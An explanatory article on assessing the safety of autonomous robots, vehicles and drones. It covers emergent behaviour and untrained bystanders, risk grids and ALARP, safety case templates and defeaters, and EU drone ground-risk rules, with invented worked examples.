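# Emergent behaviour and untrained bystanders in the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles and robots

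## What the two criteria mean and how they enter a risk assessment

Autonomous vehicles and robots are machines that choose their own actions in the physical world with little or no direct human control. Examples include robotaxis, delivery robots, inspection drones and the self-driving trolleys that carry linen around hospitals. Before a company uses such a machine near people, it normally carries out a safety assessment. Engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone, estimate how often each might happen and how severe the harm would be, and check the result against a stated test of what is acceptable.

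Emergent behaviour and untrained bystanders make this procedure harder to apply to autonomous machines. Emergent behaviour is behaviour nobody specified, which may arise when the machine's parts, its software, other machines and the people around it interact in situations no designer anticipated. The people the machine might hurt are often untrained bystanders, who neither operate it nor know how it behaves, and who never agreed to the risk. The usual estimates rest on the unstated assumption that engineers understand the machine and that the people near it have learned to work beside it.

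### The basic terms

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) begins by defining an autonomous system as one that "can operate independently of human control". London's Docklands Light Railway already meets that definition, but barriers keep people off the track and signals govern the trains. The paper is concerned with systems that are harder to make safe because their surroundings are complex, changing or only partly visible to their sensors, and because their makers can state their goals only in part. A person asked to drive from York to London works out the details on the way, and in a driverless car a computer has to do this instead.

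The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) for which the designers built the system. McDermid and his co-authors prefer "operational domain model", so that the idea also covers ships and care robots. They add that designers must plan for the machine entering and leaving its domain, because expecting it always to stay inside is unrealistic.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a stricter definition from the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident when it coincides with the worst surrounding conditions. This definition is practical because designers control the machine's state but have much less control over who is standing next to it. For example, a delivery robot moving fast past a parked van,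 with no view behind the van, is in a hazardous state whether or not a child is there. Hazards also depend on place, and McDermid's team observe that the same humanoid robot would bring different hazards to a retirement home and to a factory.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and engineers commonly read it off a grid. In a widely copied grid from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the assessor picks a column for severity and a row for probability. "Catastrophic" severity includes a death or a permanent total disability; "critical" includes a permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital; "marginal" means an injury that causes the loss of at least one working day; and "negligible" means an injury that causes no lost working days.

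| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A robot that could kill somebody stays in the left-hand column however unlikely that is, and nothing in that column is rated "low". The only exception is a sixth row, "eliminated", for hazards that the designers have removed altogether.

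A risk criterion is the stated test for deciding whether the grid's rating is good enough. The best-known British source is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, date it to 2001 and describe it as widely used in industry. HSE sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and a risk in the middle band must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under that test, the operator may leave out a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. HSE sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

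So a bystander criterion of a sort has long existed, because a chance of death that an employer may tolerate for staff can be unacceptable for a passer-by. Relying heavily on the two figures would be a mistake, though. HSE calls them guidelines and concedes that they "rarely bite", because most industries do far better and public concern usually determines what is acceptable before the figures do.

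### Three senses of emergent behaviour

Engineers use "emergent" in at least three senses. The oldest describes accidents that parts cause together even though each works as specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect examples in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could cut the descent engines. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for them, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software interpreted these signals as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. In a milder case, a rental company in Washington state fitted cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion of a ferry triggered the device, and tow trucks had to drag the cars ashore.

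Learned behaviour that nobody specified is a newer concern. Engineers who use machine learning train a program on examples instead of writing its rules, so the objectives are "not directly defined", as McDermid and colleagues put it. For example, the specification does not state what a pedestrian looks like, so an assessor has no rule to check the program against. Good results on the test images do not establish what the program has learned to recognise.

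Harm can also come from the joint effects of many machines, people and pieces of infrastructure. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) explain that whether an analysis includes these effects depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. An analyst studying how one automated vehicle performs can treat it as a set of sensors, computers and actuators, but one studying a mobility service has to include the other traffic and the city's infrastructure. Their example of harm at this scale is air pollution, which no single car produces in a damaging amount at any one moment. Similarly, a robotaxi could pass every test on its own and still, together with fifty others, block a road that ambulances need.

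Definitions of emergent behaviour differ on how surprising it must be. The 2021 framework reserves the term for behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts and their interactions alone. The Mars lander hardly meets that test, since anyone who had compared the sensor noise with the shutdown rule would have seen the problem. The framework's own example, the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, may not meet it either, because the framework acknowledges that a simulation with pilots might have exposed the fault. For safety assessment, it is more useful to call behaviour emergent if the whole system shows it but no single part would when specified or tested alone, even if a more diligent team would have foreseen it.

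### Safety as a property of the whole

The central claim of the system-safety school is that safety is not a property of individual parts, because accidents can happen when every part is working. Traditional analysis, as Leveson and Thomas describe it, divides a machine into components, estimates how likely each is to fail, and combines the results. This works when components act independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not feed back on one another, but software-heavy systems often break those conditions. Leveson and Thomas therefore treat safety as something designers must control from above, by enforcing constraints on how the parts interact, much as air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart when every airline would prefer to land at the same busy time. Dobbe repeats the school's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

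Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison their method found all the accident scenarios the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they are promoting the method and the handbook deliberately leaves out references. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) are sympathetic to the approach but doubt that it yet captures the interactions between engineering, company management and regulation.

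Burton and McDermid explain how complexity leads to doubt about the safety argument itself. The environment and the machine are both unpredictable, and decisions have passed from a person to a computer that lacks the person's grasp of context. These conditions create what they call a semantic gap between what people intend and what they manage to specify. Three kinds of uncertainty follow. Specification uncertainty is not knowing what safe behaviour would be in every situation the machine may meet. Technical uncertainty is not knowing how the machine will perform, for instance when bad weather degrades a sensor or an event is unlike anything in the training data. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety case, which is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That argument may be incomplete, or it may no longer be correct.

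Burton and McDermid tie this to a car standard, ISO 21448, which deals with vehicles that cause danger without any component breaking. In the standard, a situation that exposes a weakness is a "triggering condition". Engineers can design around the ones they know, such as low sun shining into a camera. For the unknown ones they have to argue that few remain, and the standard gives no guidance on how many are acceptable. Burton and McDermid conclude that machines need resilience, the capacity to absorb what nobody foresaw, as well as robustness against known problems. Their account is conceptual, and they leave it to future research to measure how hard a task is to assure. They do rank tasks, however, with recognising speed-limit signs leaving much less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians in a city.

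### Who the bystanders are, and what training buys

Pedestrians, children and drivers in the next lane are clear examples of untrained bystanders. The drivers are licensed, but their lessons did not cover how a robotaxi decides to pull out. In the 2021 framework, McDermid and colleagues refer to "unwilling or unknowing participants" in a system, a phrase that describes these bystanders well.

Other people fall in between. A police officer has authority over traffic and practice in emergencies, but may not know how to make an empty car reverse. A passenger has chosen the ride and perhaps read a screen of instructions, but does not operate the vehicle. A cleaner who shares a corridor with a robot every night learns how it behaves, but may never have been shown the stop button. Such cases make it hard to apply the formal distinction between involved and uninvolved people that some frameworks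 use, including a British assurance template and the European drone rules.

The machinery standard ISO 12100 helps show what the cleaner lacks. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) lists the factors in that standard that affect whether a person can avoid harm, including the person's skill, agility, awareness of the danger and experience of similar machines, and how suddenly the danger arrives. Training improves several of these. Trained workers understand the warning light, keep their distance, and find the stop button without looking for it. They have also, in some sense, accepted the risk as part of a job they are paid for and can leave, whereas a passer-by has neither been trained nor accepted the risk.

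Training is a poor safeguard, but a bystander's lack of it still matters in a risk assessment. The Department of Defense ranks signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last among the ways to reduce risk, after designing the hazard out, altering the design, adding engineered safeguards and fitting warning devices. It also advises against relying on these last-ranked measures alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. If the designers have removed a hazard, the bystander's ignorance of it is harmless. But most robots that move at useful speed still have some hazards, and for those hazards an assessor needs to know how much of the claimed safety depended on people knowing what to do.

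### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A mobile robot makes a hazardous movement, such as a sudden swing of its arm, 0.001 times an hour. Somebody is within reach 10% of the time. A trained worker fails to step clear in 10% of cases, and a passer-by in 60%.

- Trained worker: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 harms an hour, or one in 100,000 hours.
- Passer-by: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.00006 harms an hour, or one in about 16,700 hours.

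A fleet of 100 such robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, would hurt two workers a year in the first setting and twelve passers-by in the second. The same robot stays in the same severity column of the grid in both settings. It may also stay in the same probability row, because the verbal descriptions of the rows are loose enough for one row to include a sixfold difference.

Assessing risk one person at a time can even reverse the ranking. If the same worker is always the one within reach of a robot, that worker's yearly chance of harm is 0.02, or 1 in 50. A robot outdoors causes 0.12 harms a year, but if 10,000 different people share that risk equally, each faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 83,000. The outdoor robot looks much safer by this measure, though it harms six times as many people. HSE's limits concern deaths and this example counts any harm, but the same reversal can occur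 with deaths. HSE does recognise that a low average risk to each individual can add up to a total that the public will not accept.

Emergent behaviour undermines the estimate of 0.001 hazardous movements per hour. An engineer might derive that figure from component failure rates, but these leave out every accident in which no component fails. The engineer might instead run trials. About 3,000 hours without a hazardous movement would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.001 per hour. Burton and McDermid mention a target for automated driving of one hazardous event in ten million hours, which by the same calculation would take about 30 million hours of trials. Both calculations assume that future hours will resemble the hours in the trial. Burton and McDermid doubt this because operating environments vary too much and both the machine and its surroundings keep changing.

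Confident estimates of failure rates have been wrong before. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the American defence grid, proposes replacing the probability scale with a rating of how effective the safeguards are. This avoids relying on a probability nobody can defend, but the rating can only cover hazards that somebody has thought of.

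Bystanders make the other two figures less reliable. In a factory, managers can partly control the fraction of time that someone is within reach, using fences and shift plans. Nobody controls it on a pavement, where curious people may walk up to the robot because it is behaving oddly. The 60% is an average over people as different as an alert adult, a toddler and a man looking at his phone, so it will differ between a business district and the street outside a nursery.

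Multiplying the three figures also treats them as independent. If crowds cause the robot's perception errors, hazardous movements will tend to occur when people are near. In the extreme case, somebody is within reach during every hazardous movement, and the passer-by figure rises tenfold, to 0.0006 harms an hour.

Even the trained worker's 10% is less reliable than it seems. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. A soft touchdown in a crosswind did not trigger the wheel switches, so the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots had been trained on how the aircraft normally behaved, so they expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. When a robot moves in a way nobody specified, a worker who has learned its usual movements may likewise do little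 better than the passer-by.

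## A British assurance template that asks about both

A robot's makers have to persuade somebody that it is safe enough to use, even when nobody can reliably quantify its hazardous movements or how passers-by will react to them. In British defence work they do this with a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), contains a set of partly built safety cases for autonomous machines that use machine learning. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote the templates, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence, paid for the work.

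The templates cover emergent behaviour and untrained bystanders in neighbouring paragraphs of the reasoning behind a single claim, because either one can make that claim false. The two are not a standard pair, and no clause or defined term links them.

Bloomfield and colleagues had fairly modest machines in mind, such as a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. They describe a range of templates. At one extreme is a template for a will, where a lawyer has already done the thinking and the user fills in the names. At the other is a word-processor template, which handles some routine matters and leaves the hard thinking to the user. They offer theirs as "scaffolding" and discuss at length what could go wrong at each point.

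### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the robot stops before it touches anyone in the corridor". Evidence is the factual material that supports the claim, such as records of 500 test stops. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) also allows evidence from the design, the development process, past experience and mathematical analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would be that the test conditions were similar enough to those in the corridor. A claim that the author asserts without support is an assumption.

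The claim "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any single test to settle, so the author breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. Each breakdown needs a "side claim" to justify it, for instance by showing that the smaller claims together cover everything in the larger one.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of this structure. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which the stopping robot can illustrate:

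- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the robot bumping a wheelchair.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty timer on the test rig.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between evidence and claim. The 500 records may be accurate, but if every test used a standing adult, they show little about a crawling child.

The templates build on a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby described in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen ordinary assurance cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning, and their method includes a systematic search for defeaters, or objections to the case. People who write safety cases usually want the machine approved, and requiring them to look for objections helps counter that bias. Adelard ran two workshops in the summer of 2020 where experts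 looked for objections to its templates.

The author can sometimes answer a defeater fully with new evidence. Otherwise the author can narrow the claim, for example by keeping the robot out of the children's ward, or admit that some doubt remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, treats a case as incomplete until its author has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

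### The validity claim

The top claim in Adelard's templates is that the system is acceptably safe. The supporting argument is that the system meets its safety requirements and that those requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Requirements are valid if meeting them would make the risk both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Requirements that are clear and easy to test can still be invalid if they rest on mistaken assumptions about the people nearby.

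Bloomfield and colleagues want the acceptable level of risk stated for both involved and non-involved people. They count those who deploy and maintain the machine as involved, even if they never operate it, because they deal with it directly and can be trained. Non-involved people include the public and "other staff". The hospital cleaner from the previous section would therefore be non-involved, despite working in the building.

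They then explain that the claim could fail if engineers wrongly assumed that pedestrians always use the dedicated crossings, because the requirements would then not be valid. The authors therefore want such assumptions written down and reviewed. People may also change their behaviour once an autonomous machine is present, so deployment can make a previously true assumption false.

The same paragraph tells the assessor to consider "possible emergent issues", such as interactions between autonomous systems and strain on infrastructure. An earlier passage explains the strain on infrastructure by noting that the vehicles may depend on roads, airspace, telecommunications, satellite positioning and maps that their owners do not control, and that many vehicles may compete for them at once. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which a later section covers, put robotaxis in this kind of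 situation.

The evidence for tolerability is mostly conventional. Engineers rate each risk on a likelihood-and-severity grid before and after adding controls. Machine learning makes the likelihood hard to estimate. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues thought it plausible to claim, for the sensors of the time, that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. The grid, however, requires an estimate of how often the machine will injure someone. To derive that from the 80% figure, an engineer would need to know how many pedestrians the vehicle meets and how many of those it misses are in its path, and would have to guess how often another sensor or the untrained pedestrian prevents the collision.

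For ALARP, engineers list every possible control and then decide which are practicable. Autonomy removes some of the usual controls, since there is no operator to follow a procedure. It can also make some evidence impracticable to collect. The authors' example is millions of miles of real-world testing, which would be too slow and expensive.

An appendix gives sample requirements, including one to "reduce" the risk of injury or death to involved persons and another to "limit" it for non-involved persons. The acceptance test for both is to demonstrate that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. The project has to set the actual risk levels, whatever difference the two verbs suggest.

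### The claim about risk criteria

A separate template, for hazard analysis, requires a justification of those levels. Its first claim is that the risk criteria are adequate. The evidence would normally be an approved grid covering the different categories of people affected, perhaps with outside research on how much risk from autonomous machines people will tolerate. The assessor also has to decide which errors count as dangerous failures, because misclassifying an object may be dangerous only in certain cases.

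Bloomfield and colleagues record two defeaters against this claim. One is that it is "hard to identify involved personnel". The driver of a conventional vehicle is plainly involved, but an autonomous vehicle may have no direct operator, and a person may deal with it for only ten seconds a day. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest drawing a clear boundary, agreeing it with qualified specialists and the duty holder (the person formally accountable for the risk), and limiting contact with the machine where possible.

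The other defeater is that the tolerable level of risk may be lower than for a traditional system, or hard to assess. An organisation that copies the grid from its older machines may then approve something the public will not accept. The authors suggest expert review, consideration of the wider implications, and deployment with limits on use. These precautions are sensible, but none of them establishes what the public would tolerate. The tolerable level depends partly on people outside the assessment, so engineers cannot settle it by agreement among themselves, as they can the boundary of "involved".

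### The template filled in for a hospital robot

In this invented example, a hospital wants four robots to carry medicines and linen from a basement pharmacy to its wards. The robots travel at up to one metre a second and share two large lifts with patients' beds. The hospital uses the American grid from the previous section.

| Part of the template | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The four robots are acceptably safe for deliveries between the pharmacy and the wards |
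| Involved people | Two maintenance technicians; the pharmacy staff who load the robots |
| Non-involved people | Patients, visitors, ward nurses, cleaners, ambulance crews |
| Risk criterion | No "serious" risk to non-involved people; a "serious" risk to involved people only with a director's signature; every remaining risk must be ALARP |
| Recorded assumption | People in corridors notice a robot and step aside |
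| Emergent issue | Robots and beds compete for the lifts |
| Evidence | Braking tests, a simulation of corridor traffic, observation during a limited trial |
| Defeaters | Ward nurses sometimes unload the robots; patients' families may tolerate less risk than the grid allows |

A robot rounding a blind corner could knock over a frail patient and leave her with a lasting disability, which counts as "critical". The engineers judge the likelihood "occasional", which makes the risk "serious" on the grid and unacceptable under the criterion. They slow the robots at corners and add a sensor near the floor to detect the legs of walking frames. These changes reduce the likelihood to "remote" and the risk to "medium".

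The hospital still has to show that the remaining risk is ALARP. An attendant walking ahead of each robot would reduce the risk further, and the hospital cannot reject this measure merely because paying the attendants would cancel out the robots' savings.

A technician could lose a finger in the lifting mechanism. This risk is rated "critical" and "occasional", as the patient's was before the changes, but here a director may accept it if no practicable control remains. The technician has had training and can isolate the power before reaching in.

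The assumption that people will step aside needs checking. Suppose observers watch 400 encounters during the trial, and in 60 (15%) the person does not move. Some are using walking frames and others are looking at their phones. The engineers should then drop the assumption and require the robot to stop without any help from the person in front of it. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in a real hospital project. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* analyses a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays, and sets safety requirements that reduce reliance on people timing or interpreting things correctly.

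Ward nurses are harder to classify. The template counts them as non-involved because they are "other staff", yet some of them open the robot's drawers. The hospital could train them all, but an agency nurse on her first night shift would still be unfamiliar with the robot. Treating every nurse as non-involved requires more engineering, but the argument then does not depend on who is on the rota. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes a filled-in risk table that lists "provide training" as the measure for the hazard "unqualified person using the robot". That can work on a site that controls who comes in, but not in a hospital, which cannot train its visitors.

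The lifts show how a fleet can cause trouble that no single robot would. If each robot makes five lift journeys an hour and occupies a lift for two minutes each time, the four of them use 40 of the 120 lift-minutes available. If one lift breaks down, they need 40 of the remaining 60. Robots begin to queue in the lobby among people waiting for the same lift. The robots stay still because people are close, and a bed on its way to surgery cannot get past. The delay harms the patient, even though every robot is working as specified and there has been no collision. Allowing only two robots to run whenever a lift is out of service would cut their use to 20 minutes of the 60, but someone has to foresee the queue to write that rule.

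### York's guidance on leaving the intended context

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers much of the same ground and goes into more detail about machines in conditions they were not built for. The maker has to present a two-part argument that the machine is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and remains so outside it. The guidance defines this context through an operational domain model, the wider form of the operational design domain.

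Six activities cover operation outside the model. Suppose the hospital's model excludes wet floors and fire evacuations.

1. Engineers describe the relevant features of the world outside the model and look for hazardous scenarios there. In the guidance's own example, a drone blown out to sea has to recognise that landing may no longer be appropriate. For the hospital robot they would analyse braking on a wet floor and the movement of crowds during an evacuation.
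2. They show that the machine can recognise the boundary. It may need a stand-in measurement, as when a car treats the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of heavy rain. The hospital robot might use wheel slip to detect a wet floor.
3. They examine the transitions. The machine can be inside or outside the model and can be running autonomously or not, which gives four states and twelve possible moves between them. A robot that carries on by itself after the fire alarm sounds has moved into a state of higher risk. One that starts itself up during the evacuation has made a move that the guidance says should never happen.
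4. They choose a minimum-risk strategy, which may be to return inside the model, to adopt a set of protective behaviours or to hand control to a person.
5. They verify that the machine carries out this strategy.
6. They assemble the results into the safety argument.

The second activity is harder than it looks because Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to consider the machine approaching and crossing the boundary in both directions. In each case, recognition can come too early or too late, be mistaken, or last too briefly or too long. A robot on a floor mopped in patches might switch in and out of its safe mode every few metres, so they suggest building in a delay and erring towards early recognition.

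The fourth activity has no universal answer, and stopping is not always safe. An earlier part of the guidance considers an indoor robot with an object in its path. It compares what is there with what the robot has registered, then gives the outcome of each option. Carrying on leads to a collision, slowing down leads to a less severe one, and going round is safe if the robot has registered the object. The guidance lists "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard. During an evacuation, the hospital robot would do better to pull into an alcove, if the corridor has one.

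Handing control to a person also has problems. The guidance cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from automation. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, and they lose the skills they would need in an emergency. A hospital porter who has steered the robot once, on a training day, formally counts as an involved person but may not be much help when someone has to take over.

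The York guidance mentions untrained bystanders in several places, though not as a separate class with its own risk limit. It recommends listing children and adults separately where the difference matters, because an impact that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones. It also recommends that engineers consider "non-mission interactions", meaning encounters with people and things that have no part in the machine's task. The guidance notes that the occupants of an autonomous car and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build it judge whether that risk is acceptable. It therefore recommends documenting and communicating the basis for that judgement, which lets road users see the reasoning but does not give them a say in the decision.

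The York guidance takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leaves the ethical and legal questions to other guidance, whereas Adelard's templates make the risk criteria a claim that somebody has to defend. The York guidance also concentrates on one autonomous system at a time. It considers that system's encounters with others but does not explicitly cover the added risks of several machines collaborating. The hospital's lift queue therefore fits more naturally under Adelard's prompts about interactions and infrastructure, and the evacuation under York's six activities, so a hospital could reasonably use both.

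### What the templates cannot do

A template organises an argument about risk without measuring the risk, so the structure can be finished before the evidence exists. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents an example safety case for a hypothetical robot in a nuclear storage pond, and openly uses placeholders in several places where a real project would supply documents. A reader who sees only the diagram of a commercial safety case may find it harder to tell strong evidence from meeting minutes.

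A long list of answered objections can mislead in a similar way. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, superficial doubts that make a case look more thoroughly tested than it is. The hospital could record and dismiss twenty worries about scratched paint and low batteries without mentioning the lifts. The paper proposes recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument, so that reviewers can check why the authors dismissed it.

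Listing emergent issues does not find them either. "Interactions between autonomous systems" is a useful prompt, but an engineer could read it and still fail to foresee that a lift failure will trap beds behind robots. Bloomfield and colleagues record "impossible to identify all hazardous events" as a defeater, and suggest mitigating it by using simulation models to identify possible accident sequences. But a simulation of the corridors that leaves out the lift lobby will never produce that queue of beds. Hawkins and colleagues similarly concede that engineers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine. A later section describes methods that search more systematically for unlisted hazards.

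Whether the templates lead to safer machines is also unknown. Bloomfield and colleagues reported that a wide audience had received them well, but they had yet to apply them to a specific autonomous vehicle, which was their next step. They also left detailed treatment of human factors to future work, a considerable gap because the method's central claim depends on how untrained people behave.

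## European drone rules and the uninvolved person

Adelard's templates leave each project to decide who counts as involved, but European drone law defines this in advance, partly by what a person knows. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sets the rules for flying civil drones in the European Union. The text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's database of law, defines uninvolved persons as people who take no part in the drone's operation or do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. The rules call a drone, together with its control equipment, an unmanned aircraft system (UAS).

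A person who meets either half of the definition is uninvolved. On a film set, an actor who missed the briefing is uninvolved even though the drone is there to film her. A passer-by who overheard the briefing but has no part in the shoot is also uninvolved.

In *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counts a person as involved only if they have explicitly consented, for example to the drone flying overhead, and the operator or pilot has told them what to do in an emergency. They must also be free to watch the drone and get out of its way. A notice on a concert ticket is not enough, because the operator needs each person's consent and has to make sure they understand the risk. People walking along a street are uninvolved. So is a driver whose car the drone passes over, because the drone could distract the driver and cause a crash without touching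 the car.

EASA's test is stricter than Adelard's because it requires people to keep watching. Adelard's counts a maintenance technician as involved because somebody can train him, but under EASA's test, even a fully briefed technician becomes uninvolved once he is busy repairing something else.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on the UK version of the rule, *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions*, also requires an involved person to have instructions for what to do if the drone shows "any unplanned behaviour". Somebody who knows only the planned route is therefore still uninvolved.

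### How far away the drone must stay

The regulation sorts flights into open, specific and certified categories, in rising order of risk. Open flights need no prior permission but must obey fixed limits.

In subcategory A1, the lightest drones may fly over uninvolved people but never over an "assembly", a crowd so dense that people cannot move away. Subcategory A2 forbids flying over uninvolved people. The regulation's annex, *UAS operations in the open and specific categories* (2020), requires the A2 pilot to stay at least 30 metres from them horizontally. The pilot may reduce this to 5 metres in low-speed mode, after considering the weather, the drone's performance and whether the area below is segregated. For heavier classes, EASA (2020) tells the pilot to make sure that no uninvolved people are within range of the operation.

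A pilot can follow these limits without predicting what might go wrong. A flight outside them, such as a large drone inspecting roofs across a town, normally falls into the specific category, where the operator needs authorisation and usually must assess the risk. The certified category covers flights that carry passengers and flights too risky for the specific category.

### The ground-risk part of SORA

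The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS released the current version, 2.5, as *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024). EASA added it to the European guidance through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and has since included it in its consolidated rulebook. The decision left the version 2.0 material in force, and Norway's regulator, in *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), gave operators until 31 March 2026 to submit new applications under version 2.0. According to EASA, the main change for ground risk is that numbers replace verbal descriptions of population density. The underlying mathematical model is the same.

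EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. EASA chose this figure so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aircraft do. The target excludes involved people because they accept the risk by informed consent, although the operator must still reduce that risk. It also excludes non-fatal injuries.

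The operator first maps the ground where the drone might come down and finds its most densely populated part. The density there, with the drone's size and top speed, gives a ground-risk class. These are the classes for the three smallest sizes:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no uninvolved people | 1 | 1 | 2 |
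| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Below the controlled-area row, each tenfold rise in population density adds one class. Mitigations then subtract classes, each corresponding to roughly a 90% cut in risk. An operator can subtract one or two classes if most people below are inside buildings that the drone would not penetrate, and one or two for restricting where and when it flies. Having somebody watch the ground subtracts one, and softening the impact, for instance with a parachute, subtracts one or two.

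The final class, combined with a separate rating for the risk of mid-air collision, gives a level from I to VI called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The SAIL determines how much evidence the operator needs that the drone will stay under control. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document from the Estonian transport authority (Transpordiamet), gives the assumed rate of losing control as 10 to the power of minus SAIL per flight hour, or once in 100 hours at level II and once in 10,000 hours at level IV.

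Higher levels also require more independent checking. Up to level III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. At level IV, EASA verifies the design, and at levels V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does.

Designers can use flight tests as evidence only at the lower levels. For level III they need at least 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control, by the same reasoning as for the robot arm in the first section. Level IV would take 30,000 hours, which EASA does not consider feasible.

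### A worked ground-risk calculation

This example uses invented numbers. A drone loses control 0.0001 times an hour while flying over 1,000 people per square kilometre. When it crashes, it hits everybody within an area of 100 square metres, and every hit is fatal. That area is 0.0001 square kilometres, so it contains 0.1 people on average. EASA calls it the "critical area", and *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023) covers how to estimate it.

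0.0001 losses of control an hour × 1,000 people per km² × 0.0001 km² = 0.00001 deaths an hour

That is one death per 100,000 flight hours, ten times the target rate. Any one of these changes would bring it down to one in a million:

- The drone loses control once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000.
- It flies over 100 people per square kilometre instead of 1,000.
- Its impact area shrinks to 10 square metres.
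- Only one hit in ten is fatal.

Smaller improvements can also be combined. If the operator halves the rate of losing control, if half the people are safely indoors, and if 40% of hits are fatal, the result is again one in a million, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. The target is *fewer* than one, so a real operator would need to reduce the risk slightly further.

Assuming that every hit is fatal is pessimistic for a small drone. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), a study of hypothetical flights over Seoul, uses a fatality rate of 8–10% for a 1.1 kg drone falling from 20 metres. A drone that light would also have an impact area much smaller than 100 square metres.

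SORA's tables give a similar answer. If the invented drone is 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres a second, it belongs in class 6. Except in the riskiest airspace, that means level V, where the assumed rate of losing control is once in 100,000 hours. If buildings shelter most of the people below, the operator can subtract a class. That lowers the level to IV, where the drone's existing rate of once in 10,000 hours is good enough.

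The target is a rate per flight hour, so total deaths can grow with traffic. Drones that together fly ten million hours a year could kill nearly ten people a year and still meet the target. The British limits in the first section instead cap each person's yearly chance of death.

### Containing a drone that nobody can control

The calculation covers only the ground the operator has mapped. A drone that flies beyond it might come down on a full stadium several kilometres away, so SORA requires containment, which limits where the drone can end up.

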